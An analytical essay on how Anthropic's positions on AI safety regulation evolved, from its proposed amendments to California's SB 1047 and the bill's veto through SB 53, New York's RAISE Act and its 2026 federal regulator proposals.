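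Suppose a criminal later fine-tunes the model and uses it to cause $2 million of damage. The enrolled text would have allowed a penalty of up to $10 million if the state could show that the developer's failure to take reasonable care caused the damage. Anthropic's new liability clause would not have applied, because $2 million is far below its threshold for a catastrophe. The victims might still have sued under existing law.

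### How far was this Anthropic's doing?

Wiener gave Anthropic a good deal of credit in a statement of 15 August, quoted in TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*. He said the amendments "do not reflect 100% of the changes requested by Anthropic" but included several very reasonable ones, and he believed they met the core concerns of Anthropic "and many others in the industry". The next day, in a post reproduced by Maginative, a site covering AI, he thanked AI developers, startups and academics without naming any company.

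Calvin's overview attributed the end of the FMD to people worried about "excessive institutional overhead" and did not name Anthropic. Anthropic's main complaint was instead that the state would write safety standards too early, and GovOps kept that job. If Wiener's office had been following Anthropic's reasoning closely, it would more likely have kept an office but removed its role in issuing guidance.

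News reports differed on who had influenced the amendments. *California Weakens Bill To Prevent AI Disasters Before Final Vote*, a TechCrunch report excerpted on Slashdot, attributed several of them to Anthropic "and other opponents". *California A.I. Bill Is Amended; Vote Is Expected by End of August* described the concessions as an effort to appease OpenAI, Meta and Google that also reflected some of Anthropic's suggestions. Pluribus News' *AI ‘doomsday’ bill survives crucial Calif. test* mentioned industry critics in general.

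On 6 August the venture capital association NVCA (2024) wrote to the same committee chair, Buffy Wicks, to oppose the bill, warning that it could stifle innovation and harm California's economy. Venture capitalists had more allies in the Legislature's debate than Anthropic did. An earlier version of the bill had passed the Senate by 32 votes to 1, but the bill now faced organised resistance.

The wording of the amendments is better evidence of what changed than the statements about them. Legislators granted two of Anthropic's six main requests almost in full: they removed the rules on uniform pricing, and they made the quality of a developer's safety and security protocol relevant to whether the developer had taken reasonable care. They partly granted its requests on the Frontier Model Division and on enforcement before harm occurs. They kept the record-keeping rules for computing clusters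 and most of the whistleblower provisions that Anthropic wanted to cut.

The amendments met some of Anthropic's smaller requests. They removed the perjury clause, required companies to publish their SSPs, and added an exception making clear that developers could test a model before completing the required risk assessment. But they kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and the catch-all category of critical harm.

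Some of these matches are weaker evidence of Anthropic's influence than they seem. The July text had already placed the FMD inside GovOps, so that agency was the obvious place to move the FMD's powers whether or not Anthropic suggested it. The factors for judging an SSP also came largely from the July text's jury instructions. The $10 million minimum for fine-tuning is stronger evidence, because it is the exact figure in Anthropic's letter and the July text had no minimum.

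Anthropic probably shaped the details more than any other company, and its offer of conditional support gave Wiener a reason to listen. It is much harder to say whether the FMD would have survived without the letter. Other critics also disliked the office, and removing it was an easy concession for Wiener, who wanted to keep most of its work.

### Weakened, or only rearranged?

The Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024) reported that some people thought the changes weakened the bill but improved its chances in the Assembly. Christian Grose, a political scientist at the University of Southern California, agreed that they might help it pass. The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog listed looser legal liability among the changes Anthropic had recommended, but reported that the bill's basic framework was intact.

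The claim that the amendments weakened the bill is right about fines. A developer could no longer be fined millions of dollars for a poor safety and security protocol before anything went wrong, and removing the Frontier Model Division made officials less likely to notice that a protocol was poor. The claim is less convincing for the rest of the bill, because the amendments also brought earlier audits, binding rules for auditors, public protocols and more discretion for judges.

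Russell Wald, deputy director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, still opposed the bill for a different reason. He told the Los Angeles Times that the amendments were "more about optics than substance". In his view they appeased a couple of leading AI companies and did little for universities and the open-source community. Eight California Democrats in the US House of Representatives had urged Newsom on 15 August to veto the bill if it passed. In a letter to the Assembly's Speaker on 19 August, they acknowledged that the amendments added flexibility and clarity but still saw substantial problems with the bill's underlying design.

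Wald's phrase is hard to reconcile with the new limit on penalties, which changed what a developer could lose. His complaint about who benefited is better supported. The open-source community lost its advisory committee. Universities gained a board seat and a promise that the planned public computing cluster would go to the University of California if possible, but the cluster depended on funding the Legislature had not yet provided.

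Open-source developers got the $10 million minimum, which may have protected them more than legislators intended. The enrolled text also used that figure to define a "covered model derivative", the category of modified copies for which the original developer would have been responsible. Read literally, the definition included a copy fine-tuned for $12 million, below the compute threshold, but excluded one fine-tuned for $50,000. This was probably a drafting error, since cheap fine-tuning can be enough to remove a model's safeguards. A company would still have had to test an open model for dangerous modifications before releasing it, but could have argued that it was no longer responsible for most of the modified copies.

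## How did Anthropic judge the amended bill, and has it kept to the same reasoning since?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Newsom on 21 August 2024, six days after the committee vote. He wrote that Anthropic now saw the bill as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill" and believed its benefits "likely outweigh its costs". But the company was "not certain of this" and still found parts of the text concerning or ambiguous.

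That assessment was favourable, but Amodei did not endorse the bill. He set out its pros and cons to help Newsom decide, and never asked him to sign it. In July the company had promised support only if legislators adopted all of its amendments, so it was not committed to supporting the amended bill. In *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, a press release on the final Senate vote, Wiener's office named the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as supporters but did not mention Anthropic.

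Anthropic expected the bill to do some good. It wrote that some developers still had no SSP, that others were vague about theirs, and that nothing prevented a company from misleading the public about its plan or test results. The bill would have changed that, and Anthropic thought companies like itself could bear the cost. It also wrote that the amendments had greatly reduced its worries about innovation.

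### The remaining worries about discretion

Anthropic was uneasy that GovOps had taken over some of the Frontier Model Division's powers and could also impose binding rules on private auditors. It called the arrangement complex. Developers could decline GovOps's guidance and ignore the auditors' recommendations, but the auditors would check compliance with the whole bill, including the duty to take "reasonable care".

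Anthropic did not explain how this could go wrong, but auditors could have treated GovOps's guidance as the standard. "Reasonable care" is loose, so an auditor would have wanted something more specific to measure against. The guidance would have been the safe choice, because GovOps would also have written the auditors' rules. A developer that had considered the guidance and rejected it might then have received a bad audit report, which the Attorney General could have used in asking for a court order.

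Anthropic's "best understanding" was that the arrangement would not lead to unnecessary enforcement before any harm occurred. It thought the arrangement could produce clear standards and a working audit industry if implemented well, but could draw audits away from the bill's core safety provisions if implemented poorly.

It also called the Attorney General's power to seek injunctions before any harm "a vector for overreach", though a much narrower one than the old system of early enforcement. Enforcement as a whole had become much narrower, but the amendments had widened the power to seek court orders.

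Legislators had also kept the customer-record rules for cloud providers, the short deadline for reporting incidents, and whistleblower protections that Anthropic considered too broad.

Anthropic thought these burdens would probably be manageable if the executive branch used good judgement. If Newsom signed the bill, Anthropic wanted the government to keep a "laser focus" on catastrophic risks and "resist the temptation to commandeer SB 1047's provisions to accomplish unrelated goals".

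This is Anthropic's clearest statement about mission creep, in which a public body uses its powers for purposes beyond its original one. In July, Anthropic attributed the worry about the FMD's "opinions or political agenda" to other stakeholders, though it called the worry reasonable. In August, it gave the warning as its own advice and directed it at the government in general, since the bill no longer included the FMD.

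The two worries also differ in substance. An FMD hostile to large AI companies could have written very strict guidance on biological weapons and stayed within its mission, whereas the August warning was about leaving the mission altogether. In a hypothetical case, an Attorney General angry with a developer over deepfakes might have searched its SSP for a minor breach and sued over it. Anthropic gave no example and did not name the "unrelated goals" it had in mind. It also raised the point as advice on how to run the law, after saying that the bill was probably worth having.

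Amodei's letter did not rule out stricter regulation later. He wrote that AI was advancing so fast that some rules were urgent, but that the methods for reducing its risks were changing just as fast. He therefore favored "very adaptable regulation", such as third-party audits or requiring developers to have a safety process without the state prescribing what it contains. A prescriptive framework, like those often used in aerospace and car manufacturing, could make more sense once best practices were better established, "perhaps in as little as 2-3 years". The earliest date in that range was August 2026.

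### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, a month after the final Senate vote. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) mentioned the Board of Frontier Models once, while describing what the bill would do, and did not object to the board. He did not mention GovOps, the audits or the Attorney General's powers.

He objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings. Anthropic had made neither objection, and had approved of the focus on models that took substantial resources to develop.

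Newsom did share one of Anthropic's premises, writing that strategies for addressing catastrophic risk were "rapidly evolving", which is close to Amodei's wording five weeks earlier. But he also agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he wanted rules that kept pace with the technology. An agency with power to revise the thresholds would have partly met that aim, although the bill's cost floor would still have excluded most of the smaller models he had in mind. The veto message therefore does not suggest that distrust of a state regulator led him to veto the bill.

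### California's next law had no such office, and New York's did

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics and other experts for recommendations, and Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on their June 2025 report. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on 11 September, called the bill "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047. SB 53's main duties apply to developers that train a model using more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, but the state sets no standards for what the plan contains.

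This was close to what Anthropic had wanted in July 2024, without the new liability for catastrophes. Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, this time plainly, writing "We encourage California to pass it". It praised the bill for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". That is a harsher view of SB 1047 than Amodei had given Newsom. It also fits SB 1047's final text poorly, since developers only had to consider the state's technical guidance.

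SB 53 created no equivalent of the FMD. California's Office of Emergency Services receives and reviews reports of serious incidents. Developers must normally file these reports within 15 days, the deadline Anthropic had proposed in 2024. The office also receives confidential summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally. The Attorney General receives whistleblowers' reports. The Department of Technology advises the Legislature each year on whether to change the definitions that decide whom the law covers. GovOps only hosts a consortium to plan a public computing cluster.

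Anthropic nonetheless wrote in its endorsement of SB 53 that regulators "should have the ability to update rules as needed". In 2024 it had wanted such updates only to narrow the law's reach. Before the endorsement, legislators had removed the clause closest to Anthropic's new request, which would have let the Attorney General change by regulation which developers the law covered. Anthropic did not say which regulator should have the power to update rules, or how far that power should extend.

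Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the legal blog Alston Privacy.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is a better test of Anthropic's views on a dedicated office, because it creates one. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025. According to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), the new office is in the Department of Financial Services and is funded by fees from developers. It can enforce the law and issue regulations, and must publish an annual report on AI safety.

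On paper, that makes it stronger than the FMD, which could not have enforced the law and had little power to make binding rules. The RAISE Act also has a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, the same deadline Anthropic had criticised in SB 1047.

Anthropic supported the law anyway. Its head of external affairs, Sarah Heck, said that the California and New York laws "should inspire Congress to build on them", according to the Wikipedia article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Amodei later wrote that the company had helped pass RAISE. Neither mentioned the office, and Anthropic does not appear to have commented on it publicly.

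Anthropic's support for the RAISE Act is weak evidence that it approved of the office, since it may have accepted the office as part of a law it otherwise wanted. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that an earlier version gave the Attorney General access to developers' full safety plans, and that the office took over that role only in the final version. The Act takes effect in January 2027, so nobody yet knows how the office will use its discretion.

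### Anthropic asks for a regulator

In June 2026, two months before Amodei's two-to-three-year period began, Anthropic called for a much stronger regulator than the FMD. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed modeling AI regulation on agencies such as the Federal Aviation Administration, which oversees the safety of US aircraft. The most capable models would have to pass tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could worsen the other dangers. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. In its accompanying Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) described how a government agency might do this.

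Two more proposals followed. In October the news organisation Politico published a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for federal legislation. The three proposals differ a good deal in how far they trust the government:

| | June framework | October draft bill | November essay |
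|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests the models | Independent evaluators, possibly licensed, and eventually a government agency | Evaluators who register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves | Government agencies, or organisations they license |
| When the state can block a model | The evaluation is missing or inadequate, or there is a significant risk of catastrophe | There is an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people | The model presents an unacceptable risk to the public |
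| Who decides | An agency or a court | A federal court | The government, through a "well-defined administrative process" |

Anthropic's July 2024 position would have stopped the state from acting early against a developer that faithfully followed a weak safety plan. The June framework reversed this important part of that position. Under the framework, an independent evaluator could publish its disagreement with the developer's risk assessment. If the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe, the agency could seek a fine or a ban on releasing further models, even if no one had been hurt yet.

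Anthropic kept much of its old distrust, however. Developers would still write their own safety plans. Anthropic also listed safeguards that legislators could attach to the agency's powers. The agency might have to go to court for every penalty, and might be allowed to act only on specified violations, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding of danger, and not on its own assessment of risk. It would have to hold equally capable models to the same standards, and developers could ask a court to review its decisions quickly. The last two safeguards fairly directly address Anthropic's July 2024 worry about a political agenda, which it had then proposed to resolve by removing the FMD.

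Amodei explained the change by writing that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so early legislation could easily have missed the biggest dangers. Now, he wrote, "the risks are clearly here". His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of the proposals, says the model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser.

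This is a different condition from the one he gave Newsom. In August 2024 he had tied prescriptive rules to better-established best practices, and Anthropic did not claim in its 2026 framework that best practices had reached that point. It called the evaluation and governance of frontier AI a "young" discipline and conceded that "a mature independent evaluation ecosystem does not yet exist". The timing matches the 2024 forecast, but the justification had shifted from the maturity of the science to the size of the danger. The two are related, since it is easier to write a useful test for a danger that people have already seen. Still, someone who applied only the 2024 reasoning might have concluded in June 2026 that it was too soon for prescriptive rules.

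In a footnote, Amodei wrote that he had "mixed feelings" about SB 1047 and cited the company's two letters as his attempts to deal with the dilemma. He also added detail to the July argument from experience. He wrote that with a fixed list of safety requirements, the least important ones will very likely take up 95% of a company's compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list. He said Anthropic had seen this repeatedly in its own voluntary policies, but again did not name a requirement that had proved useless.

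In August 2026 David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, turned the case against a regulator on Anthropic. He attacked the idea of a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that license drivers. He predicted long queues of models waiting for approval, and accused Amodei of seeking rules that only Anthropic could easily meet. Amodei replied that the effects of regulation depend on its content, and that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow down the leading companies while helping smaller ones (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*).

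### A draft bill closer to 2024

The October draft would have given officials much less discretion than the June framework suggested. The Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court to stop a model, and the court would have decided every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, added that the department could never have set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model.

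That is close to what Anthropic wanted from California in July 2024. The main addition was compulsory outside evaluation, but the developer could have paid the evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI warned that auditors would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Anthropic had identified this danger itself in June and suggested that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random.

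A company spokesperson said the draft "represents the proposals" in the June framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). This is only partly right. The framework offered court enforcement as an option and allowed legislators to start with a lighter system. But it also proposed published standards for evaluators and some rulemaking by an agency, and the draft included neither.

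The two documents are also hard to reconcile on state law. In June, Anthropic wrote that Congress should override state laws on catastrophic risk only if it passed a federal regime at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. The draft would have overridden SB 53 and RAISE with a weaker federal regime. It would probably have left New York's new AI office with little to do.

Nathan Calvin, who had worked for one of SB 1047's sponsors and was by then at the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He argued that it would probably make a court order against a dangerous model harder to get than under existing law. Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quoted, thought Anthropic was more afraid that the government would enforce rules against Anthropic than that it would be unable to enforce them against everyone.

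Anthropic had a recent reason for that fear. In June the Trump administration had temporarily restricted foreign access to the company's Fable 5 model. An agency that can halt a model on its own judgement looks more dangerous to a company that the government has just restricted. But the same safeguards would also have made it harder for a competent regulator to stop a careless developer.

Within days of the leak, Anthropic told lawmakers that the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 7 December, Amodei said he had not read the text and that his team had gone beyond its intended task, according to *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (EconoTimes, 2026). The draft is therefore a poor guide to his own views,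 but his account is hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's description of the draft in October as Anthropic's proposals.

Amodei's November essay is better evidence of what he wants, and its proposal would give the government more power than either earlier one. Officials could block a model's training and internal use as well as its release. "No one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", he wrote, because a single company that defected could put the public at risk. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that he still wanted a defined procedure to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

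These 2026 proposals mainly concern the federal government. Anthropic has said states should keep full authority to legislate unless Congress passes a strong law, and has invited them to adapt its framework to their capacity. It has not said whether California should now create an office like the one it asked legislators to remove in 2024.
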